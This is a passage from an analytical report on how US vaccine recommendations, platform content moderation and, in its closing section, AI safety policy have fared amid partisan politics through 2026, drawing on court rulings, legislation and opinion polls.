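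The main category in the 2025 and 2026 changes was "shared clinical decision-making", in which a doctor and the patient or parent decide together, with no default in favour of vaccination. This is weaker than a routine recommendation but is not supposed to end insurance coverage. In surveys cited by the Congressional Research Service, nearly half of respondents mistakenly thought that it left them free to decide whether to consult a health care provider at all.

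### The replacement of the committee

Trump chose Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a lawyer and longtime critic of vaccines, as health secretary. Kennedy had been a Democrat until 2023, and he brought his own movement into Trump's coalition rather than an established Republican position. The Senate confirmed him 52 to 48 in February 2025. Mitch McConnell, who had polio as a child, was the only Republican to vote against him. Other Republican senators supported vaccination, but they would have had to oppose their own president to protect it. Republican senators with wind farms in their states faced the same problem a few months later.

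On June 9, 2025 Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of ACIP, and he began appointing replacements two days later. He also removed medical organisations from the working groups that prepare the committee's evidence, calling them special interest groups. The new members made several changes, listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026* (2026):

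- In June they recommended against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a preservative.
- In September they moved COVID-19 vaccines to shared decision-making for adults and children, and recommended against a combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, in favour of separate ones.
- In December they ended the universal recommendation of a hepatitis B dose at birth. They kept it for babies whose mothers test positive.

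The administration described these appointments in party terms. WBHM's *5 new members added to CDC vaccine advisory panel* quotes Jim O'Neill, then acting director of the CDC, thanking the new members for helping to restore confidence in vaccines "that was lost during the Biden era". O'Neill had replaced a director who lost her job weeks after the Senate confirmed her, apparently for insisting on evidence in vaccine decisions, according to CSPI's *The Straight Shot* (2025). Senior officials resigned in protest.

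The largest change was made without even the new committee's involvement. In December 2025, Trump told the health department to compare the childhood vaccine schedule with those of other developed countries. On January 5, 2026, O'Neill approved a schedule, written by federal officials, that cut the number of routinely recommended vaccinations from 17 to 11. The officials argued that fewer universal recommendations would bring the country closer to its peers and win back public trust. The Congressional Research Service found that their assessment contained little about how common the diseases are in the United States or how the country's health system works. The service also could not find any earlier president who had directed changes to the schedule.

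### What the court restored

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued in July 2025. On March 16, 2026, a federal judge in Massachusetts suspended the January schedule, 13 of Kennedy's appointments and every vote those members had taken. Murphy (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, found that officials had bypassed ACIP when they wrote the schedule. Kennedy had also skipped the usual screening of members, so the new committee probably broke a law requiring advisory panels to be "fairly balanced". The judge ruled on procedure and did not decide which vaccines children should get. He acknowledged that it was a close call whether the plaintiffs faced the kind of harm that justifies an emergency order.

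The order restored most recommendations to what they were in early 2025, but Kennedy's May 2025 decision to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines to pregnant women and to weaken the recommendation for children remains in effect. The committee could no longer meet because nearly all of its members were suspended. It is now uncertain whether a new antibody treatment that protects babies from a respiratory virus still has a federal recommendation, since the suspended members had voted for it. Woodward and Zorn (2026), in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, argued for the government that one judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". Their argument has some merit with regard to the committee, although the government could appoint new members through the ordinary screening process.

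The government appealed only the suspension of the 13 members, not the rulings on the schedule and the votes. At a hearing on October 6, the chief judge of the appeals court said the order did not explain why blocking the appointees was legally justified (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). The plaintiffs could therefore lose the appeal and still keep the old schedule, at least until a new committee votes.

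The administration has prepared for such a vote. In spring 2026 it gave ACIP a new charter that puts more emphasis on gaps in vaccine safety research. On May 29 Trump signed an order telling the CDC and ACIP to review the January schedule and update their recommendations, this time through the committee. If Kennedy or a successor screens new members properly and they vote for the same changes, the procedural objections that succeeded in March will be much weaker. A second lawsuit, by a group of states, is also going ahead in California, according to Law360's *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul*.

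Politics may slow the rollback of vaccine safeguards more than the courts do. Newsday reported that by March the White House seemed to be shifting its focus from vaccines to healthy food ahead of the midterm elections. That would make sense for a party whose voters mostly support childhood vaccines.

### Five safeguards, judged separately

Asking whether vaccine safeguards survived gives a different answer for each part of the system. This is roughly how they stood in late 2026:

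| Safeguard | Legal force | Operation | Openness and independence | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing by the FDA | Intact | Continues, with narrower approval of COVID-19 vaccines | Weaker | Manufacturers still have to apply |
| Federal recommendations | Mostly restored by court order | Committee unable to meet | Badly damaged | Many doctors and states follow the paediatricians' schedule instead |
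| School mandates | In force in nearly every state | Continue, with more exemptions | Little changed, since states run them | Slowly falling |
| Insurance coverage | Intact | Continues | Tied to a committee that the health secretary appoints | Major insurers have promised to keep paying |
| Actual uptake | Depends mainly on state school laws | Clinics continue, but health departments have lost federal money | States still report their figures | MMR coverage below the 95% target |

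The law on licensing has changed least, because a statute sets the standard a vaccine must meet, but the people applying that standard have changed. Peter Marks, who had run the FDA's vaccine centre since 2016, resigned under pressure in March 2025. That August the agency limited its approval of the new COVID-19 vaccines to people aged 65 and over and to younger people with a condition that puts them at high risk.

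The federal recommendations are the clearest case of hollowing out. ACIP kept its name and legal powers but lost its experienced members and usual methods. Doctors' organisations that used to help write the schedule now offer a competing one. The American Academy of Pediatrics endorsed the CDC's childhood schedule from 1995 to 2024, but it now publishes its own, with the support of 12 other professional groups. When it first published its own schedule, Kennedy warned that doctors who departed from the official list would not have the usual protection from lawsuits.

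School mandates have lasted better, partly because Kennedy cannot repeal state laws. But only California, Connecticut, Maine and New York limit exemptions to medical reasons, according to Deseret News (2025). Parents in other states can usually avoid the mandates by citing religion or personal belief, so compliance can fall without any change in the law.

Insurers have supported the older recommendations. In September 2025 their trade association, AHIP, announced that its members would cover every vaccine that ACIP had recommended as of September 1, 2025, until the end of 2026. In May 2026 it extended the promise to the end of 2027, but the new wording covers "all ACIP-recommended immunizations" and gives no cutoff date. The original date protected patients from later changes to the committee's recommendations. Without it, coverage could shrink if the committee shortens its list. The promise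 also does not necessarily apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan. Such plans cover more than 60% of people with private insurance and are exempt from state coverage laws, so these people's main protection is the federal coverage requirement, which depends on ACIP's recommendations.

### Measles: party, access and complacency

In November 2026, the Pan American Health Organization decided that the United States had lost the measles elimination status it had held since 2000. *Measles Elimination Status* (Michaud, 2026) reports 5,412 cases between January 2025 and November 13, 2026, with three deaths in 2025 and eight in 2026. Measles is so contagious that about 95% of people need immunity to prevent large outbreaks. The share of kindergartners with both MMR doses fell from 95.2% in 2019–20 to 92.4% in 2025–26.

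The outbreak in West Texas began in January 2025, before Kennedy took office, and vaccination coverage had already fallen to 92.5% in the 2024–25 school year. Republican opposition to mandates grew during the pandemic, which fits the timing better than his tenure does. Parents who skip or delay vaccines are more likely to be Republican, according to a Washington Post and KFF survey described by Black Belt News Network, but they are also more likely to be under 35, to be religious or to homeschool. In the same survey, covered by The Spokesman-Review, 8% of Democratic parents had skipped or delayed a vaccine other than those for flu and COVID-19, compared with 36% of white parents who called themselves very religious. Because religion and party overlap so much in the United States, the survey cannot show how much of the difference comes from party.

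CDC figures suggest that deliberate refusal explains only part of the decline in MMR vaccination among kindergartners. Between 2019–20 and 2024–25, the share who were not up to date on MMR rose by 2.7 percentage points, from 4.8% to 7.5%. The share with an exemption from any vaccine rose by only 1.1 points, from 2.5% to 3.6%. So even if every new exemption covered MMR, more than half of the increase came from children whose parents had not claimed an exemption. Some of these children had missed appointments during the pandemic or lacked paperwork, and some schools presumably stopped following up.

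State law also seems to matter more than how a state votes. Idaho and West Virginia are both among the most Republican states, yet in 2025–26 Idaho had the lowest MMR coverage, at 75.2%, and West Virginia the highest, at 98.9%. Idaho lets parents opt out easily, while West Virginia accepted only medical exemptions until its governor ordered the state to allow religious ones in 2025, which led to a series of lawsuits. West Virginia's high coverage suggests that a firm mandate can keep working among voters whose party has turned against mandates, although a new exemption may take years to affect the figures.

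Canada had 5,463 measles cases in 2025, about twenty times as many per person as the United States, and lost its elimination status that November, without any equivalent of the purge at ACIP. In CIDRAP's *Canada loses measles elimination status after record year of outbreaks* (2025), a Canadian scientist blames a shortage of family doctors, lower public health funding and less outreach to religious and rural communities. These problems can also increase distrust. HealthDay's *New KFF Poll Reveals Who Is Most Likely To Endorse Vaccine Myths* (2026) reported that Americans without a health care provider they trust are more likely to believe false claims about vaccines. Complacency probably contributes in both countries, since few young parents have seen measles, but its effect is hard to measure separately.

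Party politics may have weakened the response to measles outbreaks more than it reduced the vaccination coverage that prevents them. During an outbreak centred on New York in 2018–19, local officials ordered vaccinations, fined parents who refused and kept unvaccinated children out of school. People in the affected areas received 60,000 MMR doses within a few months. Trump, then in his first term, told parents that "vaccinations are so important". The outbreak ended in less than a year. Michaud found little evidence that Texas, New Mexico or South Carolina took similar measures in 2025. Kennedy played down the risks of measles, and in January 2026 the CDC's deputy director called the outbreaks "just the cost of doing business". By contrast, the agency's current director, Erica Schwartz, calls the MMR vaccine "absolutely safe", and in October 2026 the CDC offered state and local health departments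 another $100 million to fight measles.

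## Why were some kinds of content moderation dropped while others became law?

Content moderation is labelling, hiding or removing what people post online. Unlike pollution limits and school vaccine requirements, it is mostly company policy. American law seldom requires it, and the First Amendment, which protects speech from the government, would stop Congress from requiring much more. This makes it the closest precedent for AI safeguards, which also began mostly as voluntary policies at a few large companies.

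Much the same companies ran all five of these safeguards, with very different results:

| Safeguard | How it worked | What US law required | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Outside organisations rated posts, and the company labelled the false ones | Nothing | Meta ended it in the US in 2025 and is testing a replacement in Latin America |
| Removal of false health or election claims | The company deleted posts and suspended repeat offenders | Nothing | X stopped enforcing its COVID-19 rule in 2022; Meta and YouTube have narrowed theirs |
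| Sharing of threats | Federal agencies and companies warned each other about foreign influence campaigns and false election information | Nothing | The Trump administration closed or cut the main federal units in 2025 |
| Outside research access | Companies gave academics tools for studying what was spreading | Nothing | X ended free access in 2023; Meta replaced its main tool in 2024 with one open to fewer people |
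| Detection of child sexual abuse material | Software compared uploads with known images | Companies must report what they find but need not look for it | Continues |

Software detects abuse images by comparing a digital fingerprint of each upload with the fingerprints of images that investigators have already identified. Microsoft developed the best-known version, PhotoDNA, with Dartmouth College in 2009 and gave it away. Companies send their matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which received 20.5 million reports in 2024. Encryption has threatened this work more than elections have. Meta could no longer scan the contents of private messages on Messenger once it began encrypting them by default in 2023.

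### How moderation became partisan

Facebook announced its fact-checking programme in 2016 after critics accused it of spreading false stories around Donald Trump's first election (Lacourt, 2025, *Meta terminates its fact-checking programme*). Many of those stories had favoured Trump, so the programme could easily look like a response to his victory. But for its first few years, it dealt mostly with hoaxes that no prominent politician wanted to defend.

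That changed in 2020, when Twitter began labelling Trump's own posts. Crikey noted that Twitter repeatedly applied its new fact-check label to him, especially for claims about mail-in ballots. Two days after the first label, Trump signed an order against "online censorship", which Joe Biden revoked a year later. In October Twitter blocked links to a New York Post story based on files from a laptop that had belonged to Biden's son Hunter, citing its rule against hacked material. The Daily Signal's *Twitter's Censorship of the New York Post Is Un-American* objected that the same rule would have blocked most reporting on Trump's alleged links to Russia. Twitter lifted the block within two days, and its chief executive called it a mistake. After the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021, Twitter, Facebook and YouTube suspended Trump's accounts.

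During the pandemic, a Democratic president also began to champion content moderation. In July 2021, Biden said that platforms were "killing people" by letting false claims about vaccines spread. That year, Florida and Texas, both run by Republicans, passed laws limiting what large platforms could remove.

### Agreeing that a post is false

Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, tested whether the parties disagree about removing falsehoods because they disagree about what is false. In the summer of 2021, they showed 1,120 American Democrats and Republicans two false political headlines each, one that suited the person's own party and one that suited the other, with a note that fact-checkers had found them false.

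| Response to a false headline | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The company should remove it | 69% | 34% |
| I would report it as harmful | 49% | 27% |
| Removing it would be censorship | 29% | 65% |

Some people did not believe the note, and rated about a fifth of the headlines as at least somewhat accurate. But the gap was nearly the same among those who agreed that the headline was false. Republicans were as willing to remove falsehoods that helped their side as falsehoods that hurt it, so they were not simply protecting their own party. About 75% of Democrats wanted to remove a falsehood that helped Republicans, while 64% wanted to remove one that helped Democrats.

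So better evidence about which posts are false would have done little to settle the argument, because the two sides disagreed about whether a company should remove a falsehood at all. Appel and colleagues could not tell whether this disagreement came from deep values or from the influence of party leaders. They cite a study from some fifteen years earlier that found Democrats keener than Republicans to protect free speech, which suggests that leaders played a part. They also tested only headlines that attacked politicians. *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* surveyed 2,564 people about posts denying the Holocaust, climate change, election results or the value of vaccines. Most preferred to act against the posts, but there was a party gap on all four subjects.

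### Neutral rules and unequal sanctions

Republicans also complained that companies punished them more often, and they were right about the numbers. In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 election, half of whom had used a pro-Trump hashtag and half a pro-Biden one. By July 2021 Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

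A neutral rule can produce a gap like this. Suppose a platform bans forged safety certificates, and 5% of Greens and 20% of Golds post one. If it suspends everyone who does, it will suspend Golds four times as often as Greens, even if it doesn't know how anyone votes. On Twitter, the Trump group had shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites as the Biden group, according to *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024). Professional fact-checkers might have rated conservative sites unfairly, so the researchers also had politically balanced groups of ordinary people rate the sites. By those ratings, too, the Trump group had shared more links to low-quality sites.

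This shows only that unequal suspensions are poor evidence that Twitter was unfair, and the researchers say they cannot rule out some bias. A company also decides which bad behaviour to have rules about, and a rule against misinformation will more often penalise whichever side shares more of it at the time.

People outside the conservative movement also complained about moderation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025), a digital rights group, welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused many mistakes, and pointed out that some of them had suppressed LGBTQ+ content. Wyoming's health department had trouble getting its public health messages past Facebook's filters, according to court records described in Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026). Facebook also banned claims that the COVID-19 virus was man-made, then lifted the ban three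 months later, in May 2021, as more scientists called for an investigation of the laboratory theory. Such mistakes gave critics in both parties real examples to cite.

### X after 2022 and Meta in 2025

Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, in October 2022. Within a month he had cut about half the staff, restored Trump's account and stopped enforcing the rule against false claims about COVID-19. These changes followed the sale of the company, while control of the White House stayed the same. Musk also wanted to save money.

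He kept and expanded Community Notes, which Twitter had begun testing in 2021. Users propose notes that add context to a post, and a note appears only if other users who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) found that Republicans fared no better under this system than under fact-checkers. Of the 19,569 notes that raters had approved on English-language posts by Democrats and Republicans between January 2023 and June 2024, about 70% were on posts by Republicans.

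Yet Republican politicians have complained far less about Community Notes than about fact-checking. Unequal results alone do not seem to give a safeguard a party label. Community Notes probably drew fewer complaints partly because ordinary users write the notes, posts with notes stay up, and the system's best-known supporter was a Trump ally when Meta copied it.

Meta followed on January 7, 2025, thirteen days before Trump's second inauguration. It announced that it would end fact-checking in the United States, loosen its rules on topics such as immigration and gender, and stop using automated systems to look for minor violations. It said it would keep those systems for terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud.

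Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that fact-checkers had been too politically biased. FIRE, a free-speech group, had recommended changes similar to Meta's and welcomed them. But Meta was also under political pressure. Some weeks before the announcement, Brendan Carr, Trump's choice to run the Federal Communications Commission, had written to the company, accusing it of joining a "censorship cartel", SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Trump said that Meta was "probably" responding to his threats, according to an open letter from fact-checkers that Factchequeado (2025) published. Zuckerberg would have made the same announcement whether he had come to dislike fact-checking or feared the new president, so the timing is better evidence of pressure than anything the company said.

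Meta's replacement does less to limit the spread of false posts. Under the old programme, Meta showed a post to fewer people if it was rated false, but the company's *Testing Begins for Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads* (2025) says that notes will not affect a post's reach. By September 2026 Meta had 1.4 million contributors in the United States and had published just over 50,000 notes, or about one for every 28 contributors. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, thinks this ratio could discourage people from writing more.

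Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* looked at Instagram posts that the US bureau of AFP, a news agency, had fact-checked since April 2025. It found that 3.0% had a community note, compared with 20.5% on X. Meta replied that its system is newer and labels twice as many posts a day as its old fact-checking system did. Meta's claim and the 3.0% figure can both be true if contributors mostly write notes about milder subjects. The Instagram posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud.

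The change has begun to spread to countries whose voters had no part in it. Meta started testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries in September 2026, and hopes the notes will make fact-checkers unnecessary there. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, asked the company not to replace fact-checkers with notes, partly because notes often rely on fact-checkers' work (The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026)). Elsewhere, Meta renewed fact-checking contracts for 2026 with less money, according to press reports cited in the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*.

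### Pressure on researchers, agencies and advertisers

Moderation also depended on outsiders who spotted false claims and pressed companies to act. The Stanford Internet Observatory, an eight-person team, worked with the University of Washington and others to track false information about the 2020 and 2022 elections. After Republicans won the House in 2022, its Judiciary Committee investigated the researchers, and activists sued them. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the lawsuits, subpoenas and document requests cost the universities and other institutions millions of dollars in legal fees.

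In June 2024, while Biden was still president, Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reported that the team was winding down. *What the Fate of the Stanford Internet Observatory Means for Disinformation Research* (Jackson, 2024) describes how the committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, took credit and posted "Free speech wins again!" The researchers won one of the lawsuits, according to a defendant's account (DiResta, *Happy July 4 We Beat Stephen Miller in Court*), but the win did not bring the team back.

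Media Bias/Fact Check's *Disinformation Research Group at Stanford Faces Uncertain Future Amid Political Scrutiny* (2024) reported that Stanford said the observatory's child safety research would continue, while the election partnership had already announced that it would not work on future elections. No law required either kind of research, and the same university housed both, so the subject of the research seems to have affected whether it continued.

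The federal government next closed or cut back its units for countering false information and foreign influence. The Biden administration had already paused a new Disinformation Governance Board in 2022, three weeks after announcing it. Congress stopped funding the State Department's centre for countering foreign propaganda in late 2024. In February 2025 the new attorney general disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence, and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, suspended staff who had worked on false election information. The State Department closed what remained of its centre that April.

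Advertisers had given companies a commercial reason to moderate, since few brands want to appear beside a hoax. An advertisers' alliance set standards for such content, and in July 2024 the Judiciary Committee accused it of colluding against conservatives. X sued the next month, and the alliance closed within days. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, opened an inquiry into "tech censorship" in February 2025. That June it agreed to let two large advertising groups merge on the condition that they not steer clients away from publishers because of the publishers' politics. A company that wanted to bring back strict moderation would now have fewer outside allies.

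### Murthy v. Missouri and the settlements

The main legal challenge to government involvement in content moderation began in 2022, when Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals sued the Biden administration. They said officials had pressured platforms into suppressing posts about COVID-19, the Hunter Biden laptop and the 2020 election. A federal judge in Louisiana ordered many officials to stop, and an appeals court narrowed the order but upheld it, citing "unrelenting pressure" from certain officials. In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three.

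The majority found that the plaintiffs had not shown that the government caused the removals they complained of, or was likely to cause more. Platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had often used their own judgment. The court also said that many of the judge's factual findings appeared to be "clearly erroneous". It did not decide whether any official had broken the law, which left the critics' main argument open. Zuckerberg gave that argument some support in August 2024, when he wrote to Jordan that the White House had been wrong to repeatedly press Meta over COVID-19 posts, including satire. He also said that Meta had made its own decisions to remove them.

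When Trump returned to office, the government no longer wanted to defend the case. One plaintiff, Jayanta Bhattacharya, had to withdraw because he had become head of the National Institutes of Health, one of the defendants. The two sides settled in March 2026. The *Consent Decree*, from the US District Court for the Western District of Louisiana, bars the surgeon general, the CDC and CISA from threatening five named platforms with punishment unless they suppress the plaintiffs' posts. It applies only to the plaintiffs' posts and contains no admission of wrongdoing. Officials may still give platforms information or say publicly that a post is wrong.

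In *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do*, DiResta (2026) argues that the decree leaves agencies free to do what they had actually done. She was research director at the Stanford observatory and is hardly neutral, but the decree's wording supports her. The judge can do little to enforce it beyond ordering officials to withdraw a statement. Still, an official who has to tell every employee about such a decree may decide that calling a platform is not worth the trouble.

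The decree lasts ten years. A second settlement, with the conservative website The Daily Wire and others, runs until January 2036. It bars the State Department from funding or promoting tools meant to suppress or "fact-check" Americans' speech, and requires staff training in 2030 and 2035. The Justice Department (2026) announced a third settlement in May, with a plaintiff named Berenson. By settling with plaintiffs who shared its views, the administration made the end of this safeguard harder to reverse. A future president could revoke Trump's order on online censorship in a day, but would have to return to court to get out of the decrees.

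The settlements do little about pressure from the current government. Sullum (2026) points out in *A Lawsuit Settlement Highlights Trump's Hypocrisy on Government Meddling With Social Media* that the Trump administration asserts its own authority over online speech. In October 2025, for example, Apple removed an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents after the attorney general demanded it. The attorney general heads the Justice Department, which the Missouri decree does not bind.

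### The Take It Down Act

While companies were dropping these policies, Congress created a new duty to remove content. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, introduced it in 2024 with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The Senate passed it without objection in February 2025, the House passed it 409 to 2 in April, and Trump signed it on May 19. Melania Trump had campaigned for it.

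The criminal part of the Take It Down Act took effect at once, and platforms had a year to prepare. Since May 19, 2026, they have had to remove a nonconsensual intimate image, and any copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the civil penalty at $53,088 per violation. The FTC (2026) opened a complaints website on the day enforcement began. It had already sent reminders to companies including Amazon, Meta, TikTok and X, according to the ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*. It then sent warning letters to 12 companies whose tools turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The FTC states in its letters that they are not a formal finding of a violation, so they are weak evidence of compliance. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, by NCOSE, a campaign group that lobbied for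 the act, also reports the first seizures of website domains.

Under its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, the same agency opened an inquiry into companies for removing too much content and began warning them about removing too little. He evidently regarded the two as different kinds of activity.

The act could still acquire a party label. Before it passed, civil liberties groups warned that platforms facing a 48-hour deadline would delete lawful images without checking them. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online than he was. If the FTC favoured complaints from one party's politicians, the other party would have reason to stop supporting the law.

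### What set the surviving safeguards apart

The safeguards that lasted dealt with narrower harms. A digital fingerprint match shows that an image is one investigators have already identified, and the person in an intimate picture can say that she did not agree to its publication. Deciding whether a claim about a new virus is false takes more judgment, and the evidence may change. People seem to make a similar distinction about AI. In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, respondents in Germany and the United States supported adjusting an AI system's answers for accuracy and safety more strongly than adjusting them to reduce bias or promote a better society.

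The two kinds of moderation also punished different people. Distributors of abuse images have no party to defend them, whereas fact-checkers and moderators sanctioned Donald Trump while he was president. After he returned to office, Meta, X and YouTube paid about $60 million in total to settle his lawsuits over the suspension of his accounts in 2021.

Companies search for child abuse images voluntarily, but the law makes the searches easy to justify to shareholders, users and politicians. Possessing the images is a crime, and companies must report any they find. No similar law supported fact-checking, and the First Amendment would have made one difficult to write.

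These differences usually occur together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Appel and colleagues found that agreement on the facts was not enough by itself. Community Notes suggests that a safeguard can sanction one party more often without that party becoming hostile to it. A clearly defined harm with an identifiable victim seems to matter more than agreement on the facts or equal rates of sanctions.

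### Europe's Digital Services Act

The European Union gave moderation a legal basis that an American election cannot remove. Its Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023, requires them to assess and reduce the risks their services create, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual revenue. The act leaves the definition of illegal content to other laws. It also does not require companies to employ fact-checkers, so Meta could try to meet its duties without them.

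In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data. The Trump administration responded that month by barring five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the act. The next American president can lift those bans but has no power over the act, which only the EU's institutions can change.

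## Has AI safety become a partisan issue?

The quarrel over content moderation spread to AI as soon as companies had to decide what their chatbots could say. Conservatives who had objected to fact-checkers on Facebook objected to similar limits that companies placed on chatbots and called "safety". The word also covers work to stop AI from escaping human control or helping someone build a weapon, which is much less associated with either party.

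The partisan divide also differs among voters, party leaders and political donors. In late 2026, most Republican and most Democratic voters want more regulation of AI. Their leaders have begun to take opposite sides, mainly since September. The investors and companies that spend the most on AI politics are fighting each other within both parties.

### What voters want

In a survey on October 1–5, 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less (Navigator Research, *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Support for more regulation was 74% among Democrats, 61% among Republicans and 56% among independents. Independents were the least supportive, although they usually fall between Democrats and Republicans on partisan issues.

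Navigator is a progressive project, but Rasmussen Reports, whose results usually lean Republican, found much the same. In its *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, 64% of 1,074 likely voters surveyed in mid-September said the government needs to regulate AI.

The party gap depends heavily on the question. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15–16, found a small gap when people chose between safety and innovation and a large one when they judged Donald Trump's AI policy. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported an Associated Press-NORC survey of 2,140 adults from September 24–28, with a gap between those two. Figures from Pew Research Center on vaccines and climate change give a sense of scale:

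| Question | Who answered | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you put safety ahead of innovation in AI? | Likely voters, September 2026 | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Do you want more regulation of AI? | Americans, October 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Is AI developing too fast? | Adults, September 2026 | About 75% | About 50% | About 25 |
| Should public schools require the MMR vaccine? | Adults, 2025 | 86% | 52% | 34 |
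| Do you approve of Trump's AI policy? | Likely voters, September 2026 | 4% | 40% | 36 |
| Is climate change a major threat to the country? | Adults, 2022 | 78% | 23% | 55 |

The parties seem to agree more about the dangers of AI than of climate change. In the Associated Press survey, most Democrats and most Republicans said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. The comparison with climate is rough, because the climate question is about a danger and most of the AI questions are about what to do.

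Polls by the AI Policy Institute, which supports regulation, show similar results. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* cites one from June 2026 in which respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by roughly ten to one. Penta Group, a consultancy, reports a 12-point gap between the parties in the institute's polling on safety reviews before a model's release.

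The gap used to be wider, at least among politicians. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* surveyed 524 elected local officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. In between, OpenAI released ChatGPT and AI became front-page news. Support for government regulation rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. The gap fell from 32 points to 16 as AI drew more attention, although more attention to an issue often divides the parties. In both years, the two parties' officials expected similar effects from AI and disagreed mainly about policy.

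Most of these questions don't mention the downsides of a safeguard, but a Politico poll in September 2026 did. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they split over whether the United States should slow down to reduce that risk if it might fall behind other countries. Trump's voters were particularly keen to stay ahead. The Associated Press also found that Republicans cared more than Democrats about competing with China. A Republican politician who wants to turn voters against a safeguard would therefore do better to warn about falling behind China than to deny that AI is dangerous.

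### Which party voters trust on AI

Political scientists say that a party "owns" an issue when voters consistently trust it to handle that issue better. In September 2026, pollsters disagreed about which party had the advantage on AI. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported that Republicans led on AI by 42% to 40% in a New York Times/Siena poll. The lead was within the margin of error, but AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans led. A week later, Rasmussen reported a "significant" Democratic advantage.

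The most likely explanation is that neither party owns the issue. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 32% trusted Democrats more on AI and 23% trusted Trump and the Republicans, while 44% trusted neither or were unsure. On immigration, 20% trusted neither or were unsure, and on jobs and the economy, 26%. Only 18% named neither party in the Times poll, so many who named one probably had a weak preference that different wording could change. The Associated Press found that even among committed partisans, only about half thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI.

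Republican voters have not simply adopted Trump's position either. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of the job he was doing as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% weren't sure, so many could still follow him. Republicans' views of AI went from evenly split in September to 54% favourable and 39% unfavourable in early October, just after he held a summit with technology companies. The summit may not explain the change, because most Americans had heard little or nothing about the order he signed there, and older men's opinion of AI had risen even more.

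Interest in AI is growing quickly. The share of Americans who named it among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026, according to Navigator. Inflation, at 61%, was still far ahead.

### How "safety" came to sound Democratic

Researchers first used "AI safety" to mean keeping an advanced system from pursuing its own goals at humanity's expense. As Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* explained in 2024, people later applied the term to bias in lending and policing software, and then to the guardrails that companies added to chatbots to reduce lies and hate speech. A guardrail that overcorrected for racial bias could produce an all-Black portrait of America's founding fathers. Many conservatives took mistakes like this as proof that the companies were "woke", and Elon Musk campaigned to redefine safe AI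 as AI that tells the truth even when it offends people.

Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with both kinds of risk. It required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results, and it told agencies to guard against discrimination by algorithms. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order, saying that it held back innovation and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". They called for AI "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The platform's passage on AI did not mention weapons or loss of control.

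The main fight over catastrophic risk in 2024 was among Democrats. California's SB 1047 would have required companies to write a safety plan for any model that cost more than $100 million to train, and to be able to shut the model down. Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress opposed the bill, Elon Musk supported it, and the state's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it that September. The dispute labeled people more than parties. The policy writer Anton Leicht pointed out in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that a politician could now find out with one search which side an expert had taken, so safety advocates could no longer present themselves as neutral.

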